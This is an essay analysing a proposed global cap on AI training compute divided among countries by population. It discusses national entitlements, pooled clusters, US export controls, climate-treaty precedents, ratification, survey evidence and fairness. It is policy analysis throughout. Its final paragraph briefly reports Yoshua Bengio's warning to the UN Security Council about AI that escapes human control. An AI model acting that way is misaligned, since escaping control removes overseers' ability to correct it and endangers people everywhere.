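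| Country or group | Share of compute today | Share under equal division | Large runs a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 72% | 4.2% | 10 |
| China | 10% | 17% | 42 |
| India | at most 1.5% | 17.8% | 44 |
| European Union | 5–9% | 5.4% | 13 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | at most 1% | 16% | 40 |
| United States, EU, Japan, UK, South Korea, Canada and Australia | at least 77% | 13% | 33 |

The United States and its closest partners would together be due about 13% of the world's compute, less than China alone. Adding India would raise the group's share to 31%, nearly twice China's, so the balance of power would depend heavily on which side India took. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Washington research institute CSIS, describes India as forging close ties with the United States but having "a legacy of nonalignment".

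The rule would also spread compute much more widely. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each holder's share, adding up the squares, and dividing 1 by the total. The result is the number of equal holders that would be just as concentrated. Dividing compute by population would raise that number from about 2 countries today to about 14.

### How many people a large run takes

A country whose entitlement is too small for a large training run can train a smaller model, but it can't train part of the large one. The smallest population that could do a run alone is:

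N = (F / f) × (P / C)

Here F is the size of the run in FLOP, f is the number of FLOP one H100 performs in a year, and P / C is the number of people per H100-equivalent under the cap. At 40% of peak speed, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP requires about 80,000 H100s for a year. With 415 people per H100-equivalent, the run would use the yearly entitlement of about 33 million people.

| Size of run | H100s for a year | People needed, 20 million cap | People needed, 10 million cap | Who could do it alone under the 20 million cap |
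|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 8,000 | 3.3 million | 6.6 million | Most countries |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 80,000 | 33 million | 66 million | About 50 countries |
| 10²⁸ FLOP | 800,000 | 330 million | 660 million | India, China and, barely, the United States |

According to CSIS, American officials put the frontier at 10²⁶ FLOP in January 2025, so a run in the middle row is ten times that size. Canada, Poland and Malaysia could each do one such run a year and little else. Australia, Sweden, Israel and the United Arab Emirates would have to pool their entitlements with others to do one. The Netherlands and Taiwan would too, despite their central role in chipmaking.

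The count of fifty is generous because it assumes that the treaty limits operations per year, so a country can use its whole entitlement in a short burst. If the treaty limited the number of chips training at any moment, a country of 33 million would need the full year for one run. Finishing in four months would take 240,000 chips, which is the entitlement of 100 million people, and only sixteen countries have that many people.

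Developers also do experiments before the final training run. If the experiments took three times as much compute as the run, a country would need about 130 million people for its share to cover both. Roughly eleven countries have that many people, and none of them is in the European Union.

### An African pool and a European one

Sub-Saharan Africa's entitlement of 3.2 million H100-equivalents would cover 40 large runs a year. The region's governments wouldn't all have to agree to pool their shares, because Nigeria, Ethiopia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo would have 1.2 million between them, enough for 15 runs.

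One training run a year looks affordable. At the prices used above for stranded hardware, 80,000 H100-equivalents and their site would cost about $2.6 billion, or 0.13% of the region's yearly income. A cluster of that capacity built from Nvidia's GB200 chips would draw about 66 megawatts. The members would still need permission to import the chips and engineers who had managed a cluster of that size.

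They would also have to decide where to put the cluster. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that a government with compute on its soil can tax it, inspect it and require its operators to work with local partners. The other members would depend on the host, much as they now depend on foreign cloud companies. Splitting the cluster among several countries would reduce that dependence but make training somewhat less efficient. If Microsoft built the site, as in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' example set in Kenya, the host would not automatically control the models trained there.

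A European pool would start with more chips and engineers but fewer people. The European Union's share of 1.08 million H100-equivalents would cover 13 runs a year. The Union may already have that much hardware, but it is scattered. According to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centers combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's Indiana campus for Anthropic.

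*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) makes the fullest case for a pool of this kind. They propose a partnership of "bridge powers", countries with strong researchers and some compute but too little to stay at the frontier alone. They argue that the cost of running a model rises with the number of users, while the cost of training it is the same for one country as for ten. They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading cluster will cost over $20 billion. Few of these countries could pay that much alone every year.

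The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each. If the chips were only as fast as H100s, one site could finish a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP in about ten months. Under the blueprint, the sites would be in place by 2027, but Phillips-Robins and colleagues reported in June 2026 that construction had not begun, more than a year after the announcement.

A global cap would help such a pool because it would have to match America's compute entitlement rather than its spending. Brookings' *Middle Power AI Agency* judges that no coalition of middle powers can approach American spending. Under a cap without trading, American companies could train with only 840,000 H100-equivalents in total, however much they spent. The other six members of the G7 would together be entitled to about 1.07 million. In the cluster data that Abecassis and colleagues use, the United States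 has nearly fourteen times as much compute as those six countries combined. If entitlements were for sale, though, the pool would again have to compete with American spending, this time to buy them.

The blueprint's case on talent is weaker. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who left long ago for American companies, and citations are a poor guide to who can keep 100,000 chips working together. They suggest good salaries and a public mission could bring many of those who left back home, which is possible but untested at this scale.

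*Programmable Sovereignty* sets a lower goal, which is to make a country's dependence on foreign AI reversible. It treats pooled compute as the minimum that countries outside the top two need for this, and cites EuroHPC, through which European states share supercomputers, as a precedent. By that standard, a pool would only need a model good enough to fall back on if a foreign supplier cut off access, even if that model were behind the frontier.

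### What stays where it is

Dividing training rights by population would not move the companies that design AI chips, the Taiwanese factories that make them, or the suppliers of lithography machines and memory. American companies would still own most of the world's cloud computing.

Chip factories could supply the winners quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026. The winners lack at most 13.6 million, or about seven months of that output, and India's share of the shortage is about seven weeks of output. The winners would still need sites and electricity, and the United States could delay the chips by refusing to license their export.

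The United States already restricts chip exports to several of the likely winners. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the American export control agency, put into force a rule that requires a license to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Brazil, Malaysia, Singapore or Thailand, unless the customer has its headquarters in the United States, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the Commerce Secretary sees a "higher-than-normal risk" that buyers in these countries will divert chips elsewhere. Indonesia and Brazil would together be due 1.2 million H100-equivalents, most of which they could obtain only with American approval.

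The November rule also covers rented compute. Suppliers need a license for chips bound for any data center that provides Chinese companies with more than a set amount of processing power, equivalent to about 760 H100s, or 1% of what a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP needs. Unless the US changed this rule, China could use little of its entitlement by renting foreign hardware.

China is the only large winner with a substitute for Nvidia. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, equivalent to 880,000 H100s, or less than 4% of Nvidia's output. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* gives about the same share for 2026 and projects 2% for 2027, even on very aggressive assumptions about Huawei's production.

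That deficit is a severe disadvantage in an open race, but it would matter much less if each country's share were fixed. China would need only 1.4 million more H100-equivalents to fill its share, and Huawei could make them in about 19 months at its 2026 production rate.

That pace may be hard to sustain for chips that can train models. Epoch AI estimates that half of the 1.5 million are a version with slower memory, which Huawei designed for part of inference. Another 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in, and that supply may run out this year. Only about 240,000 would have Chinese-made fast memory, the kind that suits training. If Huawei had only Chinese-made fast memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. One percent of Nvidia's 2026 output is 230,000 H100-equivalents, and at that rate China would need six years to fill its entitlement,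 or somewhat less as both companies grow.

Foreign chips could close the gap much sooner. *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, estimates that exporting as many Nvidia H200s as the United States would allow could raise China's processing power by over 250% from its projected 2026 level. China would need only a 70% increase on its 2 million to fill its entitlement. The United States therefore has a good deal of control over how fast China does so, though less than it has over India or Nigeria. A war over Taiwan would stop chip supplies to nearly everyone. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to shocks in chip supply as the United States.

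Under a training cap, companies would also keep the models they had already trained, and American companies could run theirs on the 13.6 million H100-equivalents that the country could no longer use for training. Ereli (2026), in *The Compute Hierarchy*, distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to produce it, and argues that the capacity to produce it now gives states power over others. A cap on training alone would divide the right to produce new models but leave most of the capacity to run them in the United States. If AI agents do a growing share of the world's work, being able to run millions of them may matter as much as the right to train new ones.

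The American loss would come at once, while the gains elsewhere would take years. China would probably benefit first, because it already has 2 million H100-equivalents, experienced developers and its own chipmaker. India would be entitled to slightly more compute than China, but in the early years it would get bargaining power and income from its share rather than models.

### Limits set by alliance

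The United States has tried limiting countries' compute based on their relations with it rather than their population. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion rule, which sorted countries into three groups. According to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 18 allies and partners could buy unlimited chips. Countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could expect to be refused. Most other countries were in a middle group, and each had a limit on how many chips it could buy.

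Every country in the middle group, "from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia" (Rhodium Group, *Silent Saboteurs*, 2025), had the same limit. CSIS converts this limit to 49,901 H100-equivalents in total through 2027. A country could double its limit by reaching an agreement with Washington on export controls and security.

| Country | Population | Limit under the AI Diffusion rule | Entitlement under equal division |
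|---|---|---|---|
| India | 1,477 million | 49,901 | 3,560,000 |
| Switzerland | 9 million | 49,901 | 22,000 |
| Ireland (ally) | 5 million | none | 12,900 |
| China (arms embargo) | 1,413 million | exports refused | 3,400,000 |

Under the American rule, Switzerland could have imported one H100-equivalent for every 180 residents and India one for every 30,000. Equal division would give Switzerland less than half as much and India 71 times as much. The comparison is rough because the American limit covered imports for any purpose over three years, while an entitlement covers use in a single year.

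India could have hosted more than its basic limit, though the rule was much looser for chips that American companies controlled. Any Indian company that met American security standards could have had up to 320,000 H100-equivalents of its own. Approved American companies could each have kept up to 7% of their compute in any one country of the middle group. If the five largest had all done so in India, they would have had about 1 million H100-equivalents there at the end of 2025.

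According to CSIS, the rule was meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier, so that chips would not leak to China and the most advanced training would stay in allied countries. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) says it also gave Washington leverage for deals with individual countries. The United States could enforce the rule without a treaty by withholding exports, whereas equal division would require it, as the main supplier, to help reduce its own lead.

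Limits caused problems even for a supplier that could impose them. CSIS warned that telling a country "you are not allowed to try" is different from telling it that it was never going to win. It expected some countries in the middle group to build a modest AI industry of their own, or to adopt openly available models, many of them Chinese. On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cites burdens on American companies and damage to relations with dozens of countries "downgraded" to a second tier. Two weeks earlier, Anthropic's *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) had supported the rule as essential to competing with China and asked the government to strengthen it.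 BIS did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026.

Both principles can hurt the same country, such as Malaysia. CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most under the American rule, because its data center capacity was on course to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to about 3,500 in 2027. Equal division would entitle it to about 88,000 H100-equivalents, which draw roughly 70 to 120 megawatts.

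### Whether a wider spread would be safer

Abecassis and colleagues argue that in a world with two AI powers, every other country must choose between what they call dependency and weakness. A country that relies on American or Chinese systems risks losing access in a dispute, exposing its data and having to accept whatever terms the supplier sets. If it avoids those systems, it risks falling behind economically and militarily. A country that could train its own models would escape this dilemma.

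Compute can also give a country influence without a frontier model. Phillips-Robins and colleagues compare a bloc that hosts much of the world's AI infrastructure to OPEC, the group of oil exporters, and think that even a single-digit percentage of supply could do real harm if its owners could credibly take it offline. By that standard, India and a united African bloc would each be great powers in compute. The comparison works best if a country has the hardware or if American companies need to lease its entitlement, because an unused right to train that nobody wants to buy gives no such leverage.

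The blueprint supports pooling compute better than dividing it by population. Its bridge powers are countries that already have researchers, data and data centers. Spreading compute among them would limit domination by two states without giving Ethiopia more compute than Germany. The argument for equal shares per person has to rest on fairness, or on the claim that countries without an AI industry also need protection from those that have one.

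Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue for keeping democracies in the lead. Dictators have traditionally needed skilled workers, who may demand rights, and soldiers, who may rebel. AI could reduce their need for both and make surveillance cheaper. Secretive governments may also hide dangerous failures, as the Soviet Union did at Chernobyl. The paper adds that a comfortable lead is safer for everyone, because a close race would tempt democracies to cut corners on safety.

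A cap would weaken the last of these arguments, because a government that trusted the limits on its rivals would have less reason to hurry. The other two would still hold. A formula based on population would give China 17% of training compute and the European Union 5.4%, regardless of how they are governed.

The two camps agree on more than they appear to. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the blueprint, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues quote his view that authoritarian regimes are "more likely to make unsafe decisions regarding powerful AI systems". Both works argue for more compute in democracies outside the United States. Equal division per person would add some, since Japan, Britain and Canada might gain, but it would add far more in China.

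A wider spread also gives inspectors more governments to watch. Suppose each country that trains large models has a 1% chance a year of causing a disaster, independently of the others. The chance of at least one disaster is then about 2% a year with two countries and about 39% with fifty. But if the danger comes from each run rather than each country, spreading makes no difference, because the cap allows about 250 runs of 10²⁷ FLOP wherever they take place. The objection is strongest if the risk depends on the least careful government, which seems likely for stolen weights and deliberate misuse. More sites also mean more targets. Phillips-Robins and colleagues note that Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the Emirates in March 2026.

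The United States would gain the most by leaving the agreement. It could raise its training compute from 0.84 million H100-equivalents to as much as 14.4 million, a 17-fold increase, using chips it already had. India would gain nothing by leaving until it had more hardware than its entitlement allowed. The United States could also cheat in secret most easily, because the 80,000 chips needed for a large training run are 0.6% of its fleet but 4% of China's. If the winners leased out their entitlements, most chips would stay in American data centers. Inspectors would then have fewer places to visit, but the American government could also return the chips to unrestricted use more easily.

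## Judging whether governments and publics would accept it

The United States would lose the most by joining an agreement on equal division and gain the most by leaving it later, so the agreement would depend heavily on Washington. Any such treaty faces three tests. The participation test is whether each state the treaty needs would do better with it than without it, the ratification test is whether that state's legislature would approve it, and the fairness test is whether it is reasonable to expect the losers to accept it. A treaty can pass one test and fail another. For example, a treaty that split all compute between the United States and China might win both signatures and still be unfair to the other 79% of humanity.

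### What each state could gain or withhold

A compute treaty needs fewer willing members than a climate treaty. The United States and China hold about 82% of the world's AI compute, and a few governments control the supply of new chips. If those governments agreed on a cap, they could impose it on most other countries by refusing to sell them chips.

| State or group | Gap under a 20 million cap (H100-equivalents) | What it could withhold |
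|---|---|---|
| United States | −13.56 million | Chip designs, export licenses, most existing compute |
| China | +1.4 million | Rare earths, its own chips, access for inspectors |
| India | at least +3.26 million | Access to its market, sites for chips outside the treaty |
| European Union | −0.72 to +0.08 million | Dutch lithography machines, access to its market |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | +3.0 to +3.2 million | Votes at the United Nations, minerals such as tantalum, sites |

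If entitlements sold for $10,000 each per year, the United States would pay $136 billion a year, or about 0.4% of its national income. If an AI disaster would cost the country a full year's income, the payment would be worthwhile as long as the treaty cut the chance of a disaster by at least 0.4 percentage points a year. Many people who worry about AI would expect a larger reduction.

The safety benefit comes from capping total training compute, however the total is divided. An equally strict cap that left every country with its present share would protect the United States just as well, without requiring it to give up compute to other countries. The United States would therefore have reason to accept division by population only if states whose help it needed refused to sign an agreement that gave them less.

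China could refuse. There would be no inspections of Chinese data centers without its consent, and it refines around 90% of the world's rare earths. On paper, equal division would suit China very well, because it would replace the American lead with a Chinese one. One of Plan A's authors has observed that the side falling behind, currently China, has more reason to want a deal than the side in front. But China would have to admit foreign inspectors, and it would gain training rights only if the cap at the start of the treaty were well above China's break-even level of 11.8 million.

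India and the African states would gain the most but have less to bargain with. If India stayed out today, at most 1.5% of the world's compute would fall outside the cap as a result. India could threaten to host chips that companies wanted to keep outside the treaty, but the United States could respond by refusing export licenses. African governments have more than a quarter of the votes in the UN General Assembly, but the Assembly cannot force a cap on anyone. Congo and Rwanda mine more than half of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronic components, but chipmakers could probably find other supplies eventually. To get a full population share, these countries would need China's support or an appeal to principle.

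Some of the states with the strongest vetoes would receive very little. The Netherlands, which can block exports of ASML's lithography machines, would be due only about 43,000 H100-equivalents, and Taiwan about 55,000. Taiwan's participation is also a problem because most governments do not recognize it as a state and China would object to its signature.

### Robots and compute in the same deal

In July 2026, a LessWrong reviewer of Plan A predicted that the United States would reject caps based on existing numbers and that a per-capita limit would cut China's lead. This prediction fits robots, which Plan A would also cap, but for compute the United States would want caps based on existing numbers and China would prefer shares based on population.

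Even for robots, a per-capita limit would do little for the United States. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots in factories worldwide at the end of 2024, including about 2 million in China and 0.4 million in the United States. Dividing the total by population would give China 0.8 million and the United States 0.2 million. The United States would lose half its robots, and China would still have four times as many, compared with five times as many now. These figures are only a rough guide because Plan A is about future robots that AI would run.

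If negotiators used one rule for both compute and robots, the United States would have good reason to prefer one based on existing numbers. That rule would preserve the US lead in compute and China's lead in robots, whereas division by population would put China ahead in both. The reviewer suggests leaving robots out of the main deal for a year or two, partly because governments would argue over what counts as a robot. That would simplify the talks, but it would also remove an obvious trade, in which each side accepts the other's lead in one asset to protect its own in the other.

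### What governments have asked for

None of the government statements described below asks for equal per-capita shares of compute, or for a cap on the world's total.

At India's AI Impact Summit in February 2026, Michael Kratsios, the head of the American delegation, said, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In the same speech, he called climate and equity "obsessions" that serve as excuses for centralization. He offered American exports instead, with loans and technical volunteers for developing countries. In June, Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, urged countries to seek "innovation sovereignty" through partnerships among free-market economies (IANS, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026).

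President Trump repeated the rejection at the UN General Assembly in September, refusing any attempt to "construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI*, 2026). Kratsios told the Security Council the same week that he saw no case for a pause or for new global structures (Anadolu Agency, *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*). *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration would also press G20 members, ahead of their December summit in Miami, not to create AI oversight bodies.

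The Trump administration objects to new oversight bodies, so it is very unlikely to accept one that takes away 94% of its training rights. There is still a small chance of some cooperation. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) describes continuing talks with allies about joint responses to certain security threats. Few others share the White House's position, and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasts it even with that of China's leader, Xi Jinping.

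Chinese statements come closest to the reasoning behind equal division. Xinhua's *Xi calls for equitable global AI governance, unveils new cooperation body* (2026) quotes Xi warning in July against "new historical injustice" in AI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World AI Conference* (2026), issued at the same event and reprinted by Beijing Review, calls for urgent action on the "uneven distribution of resources and unfair distribution of power". Wang and Jiang, researchers at a Chinese university center, complain that advantages in computing power are concentrated in a few countries and companies.

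China's proposed remedy is more compute for everyone. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025) calls for faster construction of data centers and help for poorer countries in using AI. The Shanghai government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026) describes a later plan that also promises better access to computing power. A cap would work against both plans. However, the 2025 plan also proposes a common standard for computing power, which a treaty would need for measuring each country's share.

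Xi's concrete offers are modest. They include 5,000 places on training courses over five years and AI cooperation centers with the African Union and other regional groups. He also announced a World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding members. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Brazil and ten African countries among the founders, and Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) adds Pakistan and Indonesia. Dividing compute by population would give Brazil, Pakistan and Indonesia more than 500,000 H100-equivalents each, so the organization would be a natural place to propose it if any of them wanted to.

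India has the most to gain and has long argued for equal shares per person in climate talks. In 2007 its prime minister, Manmohan Singh, promised that Indian emissions per person would never exceed those of rich countries. India has not applied that argument to AI. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, "democratizing AI resources" was one of seven themes at India's 2026 summit, and the country's technology minister hoped that more than 80 countries would endorse the final declaration.

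African governments have asked for investment. At a summit in Kigali in April 2025, African states and the African Union backed a declaration that proposed a $60 billion fund for AI, including computing infrastructure. The fund could buy about 60% of the chips and sites needed to fill sub-Saharan Africa's entitlement if it were all spent on compute. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also proposes to fix the shortage of computing infrastructure by building more.

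The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train, but it does not limit total compute. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a shared framework for managing risks. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a yearly forum that will discuss developing countries' lack of AI capacity but cannot allocate anything.

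One likely reason for this silence is that a country demanding a per-capita share of a fixed total would have to accept a limit on its own compute. Governments with very little compute still hope to build as much as they can afford, and such a demand would commit them to a ceiling while they are still far below it.

### How equal shares fared in climate talks

The idea of equal shares became prominent through a dispute over how to count each country's contribution to global warming. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organization, ranked countries by this contribution and placed Brazil, China and India in the top five. Oceans and forests absorb part of the world's emissions, and the institute credited each country with part of this absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the largest polluters received the largest credits.

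Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, objected in *Global Warming in an Unequal World* (1991). They argued that the oceans and atmosphere belong equally to everyone, so each country's credit should depend on its population. By that count, India and China were emitting much less than the institute had claimed. They also proposed that countries that exceeded their share should buy permission from those that stayed below it, which is essentially the compute rule with tradable entitlements.

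In the 1990s the Global Commons Institute, a small London group, developed a gradual version called contraction and convergence. World emissions would fall each year while national shares moved from their existing levels to equal amounts per person by an agreed date. India and a group of African states pressed for language based on this idea on the last night of the Kyoto climate conference in December 1997. The American delegation replied that it might belong in a later agreement, and it was left out of the final text.

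The Kyoto Protocol instead gave each industrial country a target based on its 1990 emissions. The United States was to cut its emissions by 7%, the European Union by 8% and Japan by 6%. Countries with high past emissions kept high allowances, an approach called grandfathering, while developing countries had no limits. The Paris Agreement of 2015 let every country set its own target rather than dividing a total among them.

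Compute would be harder to divide equally than carbon emissions. In 1990 the United States produced about five times its population share of carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, but it now holds about 17 times its population share of compute. Companies also paid for their chips, whereas nobody built the atmosphere. Unlike cutting a country's emissions, cutting its training compute may leave its rivals stronger.

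The United States could also block a compute treaty more easily than it could block the Kyoto Protocol. Kyoto needed ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrial countries that produced at least 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States produced about 36%, so the others could bring the treaty into force without it, and did so in 2005 after Russia joined. If a compute treaty required ratification by countries with 55% of the world's compute, the United States could block it alone, because all other countries together have only 28%.

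Dividing compute by population would be easier than dividing carbon dioxide emissions only in enforcement, because advanced chips come from a handful of factories while carbon dioxide comes from billions of engines, boilers and fields.

### Whether legislatures would ratify

The US Constitution requires two-thirds of the senators present to approve a treaty. In July 1997, five months before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any climate agreement that bound industrial countries without also binding developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The resolution had no legal force, but President Clinton never submitted the protocol to the Senate.

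Dividing compute by population would meet the first of those conditions, since every country would have a limit from the start. A senator might still object that the limits for India and Nigeria were far above what they used. The second condition would be much harder to meet. Even if the economic harm were small, a treaty that entitled China to four times as much training compute as the United States would be easy to attack.

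A treaty would also be hard to ratify, because it needs 67 votes if all 100 senators vote. Donald Trump won 31 states in 2024. Even if all 38 senators from the other 19 states supported the treaty, it would need 29 votes from states that Trump won. A president could instead ask both houses to approve the deal by simple majority, as Congress did with the North American Free Trade Agreement in 1993, but only a president who wanted the deal would do so.

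The US Senate has approved limits on a strategic asset before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 capped battleship tonnage in a 5:5:3 ratio for the United States, Britain and Japan, and the Senate consented by 74 votes to 1. The ratio largely followed existing strength. Dividing tonnage by population, without counting colonies, would have given Japan more than Britain. Unlike a division of compute by population, the treaty did not put the United States behind any other country. But basing limits on existing strength also has a danger. Many Japanese officers resented their country's lower ratio, and Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty.

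Ratification would be easier in the winning countries. China's top legislative committee is unlikely to oppose the leadership. India's government can ratify a treaty itself and needs Parliament only to change domestic law. Nigeria's National Assembly would have to pass the treaty as a statute. The European Union could be slow, because if the treaty covered matters under its member states' control, each state would have to ratify it separately. Some member states had still not ratified the Union's trade agreement with Canada nearly a decade after it was signed in 2016.

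### What voters say about equal shares

Surveys on climate policy suggest that voters like equal shares more than their governments do. *Majority support for global redistributive and climate policies* (Fabre, Douenne and Mattauch, 2025) provides the largest set of evidence. It first uses a 2021–2022 survey that asked 40,680 people in 20 high- and middle-income countries how the world should divide a limited carbon budget among countries. Equal shares per person was the most popular principle and had majority support in every country, with at least 84% support among people who were not indifferent.

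Grandfathering, which bases shares on existing use, was the least popular principle everywhere, but 54% of respondents with an opinion still favored it across the high-income countries where the survey asked about it. Respondents rated each principle separately, so some must have approved of both grandfathering and equal shares. The answers show that equal shares sound fair to people, but not that people would reject a treaty based on existing use.

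Support was lower when the survey stated the cost. A global carbon tax that paid everyone the same basic income should redistribute about as much money as tradable equal shares. But in high-income countries, support for the tax was 28 percentage points lower than for a carbon budget divided into tradable national shares, and the tax had no majority in the English-speaking countries. Fabre and his coauthors suggest that people may also think a fixed limit is more effective than a tax.

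In 2023, they surveyed 5,000 Americans and 3,000 people in France, Germany, Spain and Britain. They described a worldwide cap on carbon emissions in which companies would buy permits and the revenue would be shared equally among all adults on Earth. They told respondents that a typical person in their country would lose money, and tested whether they had understood. Even so, 76% of Europeans and 54% of Americans supported the plan.

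Several checks suggest that most people who said they supported the climate scheme meant it. In one, respondents reported only how many policies on a list they supported, and some lists included the scheme. Comparing the counts from lists with and without the scheme shows how many people support it without anyone having to reveal their own view. Support measured this way was not significantly lower than in the direct question. In another check, respondents were asked whether they would sign a petition for the scheme and were told that the result would be sent to their head of state's office. Support fell by seven percentage points in Europe and did not change significantly in the United States.

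The American majority was fragile, however. Support was 74% among Biden voters and 26% among Trump voters. To imitate a hostile campaign, Fabre and colleagues showed some Americans six arguments against the scheme and three in favor. This lowered support by 11 points, although about half of respondents across all the groups remained in favor. The companies that stand to lose from a compute treaty could pay for a much longer campaign.

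Fabre (2025), in *Public Acceptance of International Redistribution in High-Income Countries*, repeated the exercise with 12,001 people in eleven countries, including Japan, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States. This time 55% accepted the scheme, from 49% in the United States and Russia to 85% in Saudi Arabia. Fabre told American respondents that the scheme would cost the average person $90 a month. Equal division of compute would cost about $32 a month per American at the high price for entitlements and about $3 at the low price.

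Acceptance hardly depended on which other countries joined. When members produced 33% of the world's emissions, 65% of respondents accepted the scheme, compared with 68% when members produced 72%. Showing respondents a map of each country's gain or loss lowered acceptance by nearly seven points. Fabre also asked people to guess the scheme's level of support. The typical respondent underestimated support in their own country by 16 points, and people outside the United States underestimated American support by 22 points. Politicians who also underestimate support may never propose such a policy.

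They are also silent because few voters are asking for it. When the survey let people describe their concerns or wishes in their own words, 31% of answers were about money, the most common topic. Among those asked to name an important issue that public debate neglects, almost nobody mentioned global inequality. People may accept a policy in a survey without choosing a candidate because of it.

Neither survey asked about AI. The climate scheme would cost respondents only money, but a compute treaty would also reduce their country's relative power, which matters to voters. Nobody asked Americans whether they would accept a quarter as many training rights as China. Europeans liked the climate scheme more when China joined, presumably because China would then share the burden, but China would gain from an equal division of compute. The scheme in the 2025 survey departed from equal shares so that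 China would neither gain nor lose.

The most relevant result may come from the 2023 survey, in which people rated a proposal to make each country's voting rights in bodies such as the UN and the International Monetary Fund proportional to its population. Of those with an opinion, 58% of Americans and 71% of Europeans supported it. This suggests that some voters would give up influence for equality, but the question did not mention what China or India would gain. A useful survey would state each country's share of compute, name the rivals that would gain, and include arguments from both sides.

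### Whether it is fair to ask the losers

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed judging a rule by whether anyone could reasonably reject it, which means comparing the objections of the individuals it affects. Americans' financial objection to equal division is weak, though other objections are harder to dismiss. At $10,000 per entitlement, the rule would cost the average American less than 0.5% of income, while the average person in Malawi would gain nearly 5% if the government passed the money on.

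American companies and their shareholders paid for the chips and took the risk that AI would earn nothing, yet people who took no risk would receive most of the rights. Defenders of equal division can reply that a cap creates a limited right to train, which the companies never bought. The companies would keep their hardware, and if the cap covered only training, they could still sell inference. On this view, past investment is a reason for compensation, regardless of what courts would award, but not for a permanent 72% share of the right.

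Owners could add that they invested under rules that allowed unlimited training. This is a fair objection to a sudden change and a reason to give notice. It has become weaker since September 2026, when the heads of major AI companies asked the UN to set controls on the technology (ABC News, *Tech leaders to UN*, 2026). *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'* (Roytburg, 2026) names the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI among them. Companies that ask for limits can hardly call a limit unforeseeable, though they did not ask for one that would cut American training by 94%.

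Another objection is that trade already spreads the benefits. Kratsios says that a billion people use the leading American AI services and that more than three-quarters of them live abroad. If so, Americans' share of users is at most six times their share of the world's population, while their share of hardware is 17 times their population share. People in Nigeria can use a model trained in Texas even if their country owns no chips, and they may gain more from a cheap, excellent model than from a local one that is years behind.

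The best reply is that customers need the seller's permission. In February 2026, Kratsios criticized the previous administration for placing partner countries in a second tier, and in November the United States began requiring licenses for chips bound for Indonesia, Brazil and three other countries. A billion users is also only about 12% of humanity. Trade has spread AI use widely but left decisions about training, prices and access with a few companies and one government.

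If the world limits AI training because it is dangerous, somebody has to decide who may still do it. The countries that gain from dividing compute by population would argue first that a person in Lagos has as good a claim as one in Seattle. They would add that dividing it by existing use would reward countries for having started early, which is especially hard to justify to countries that export controls have kept from buying chips.

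The rule gives entitlements to governments, so an Ethiopian whose rulers lease out the country's share and keep the money gains no standing. Paying the lease income directly to residents would answer this criticism. A critic could also say that equal respect requires equal access to what AI produces, such as medical advice or teaching, rather than equal rights to train models, which most people would never want to do. This criticism is stronger, because there are cheaper ways to provide access than dividing training rights.

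The winners could also argue from shared risk. Yoshua Bengio warned the Security Council in September about AI that escapes human control, a danger that "none can contain alone", according to The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026). Such a disaster would also harm people in countries without any AI industry, who had no part in the decisions that led to it and earned little from them. It seems right that those who impose a risk on others should compensate them or give them a say.

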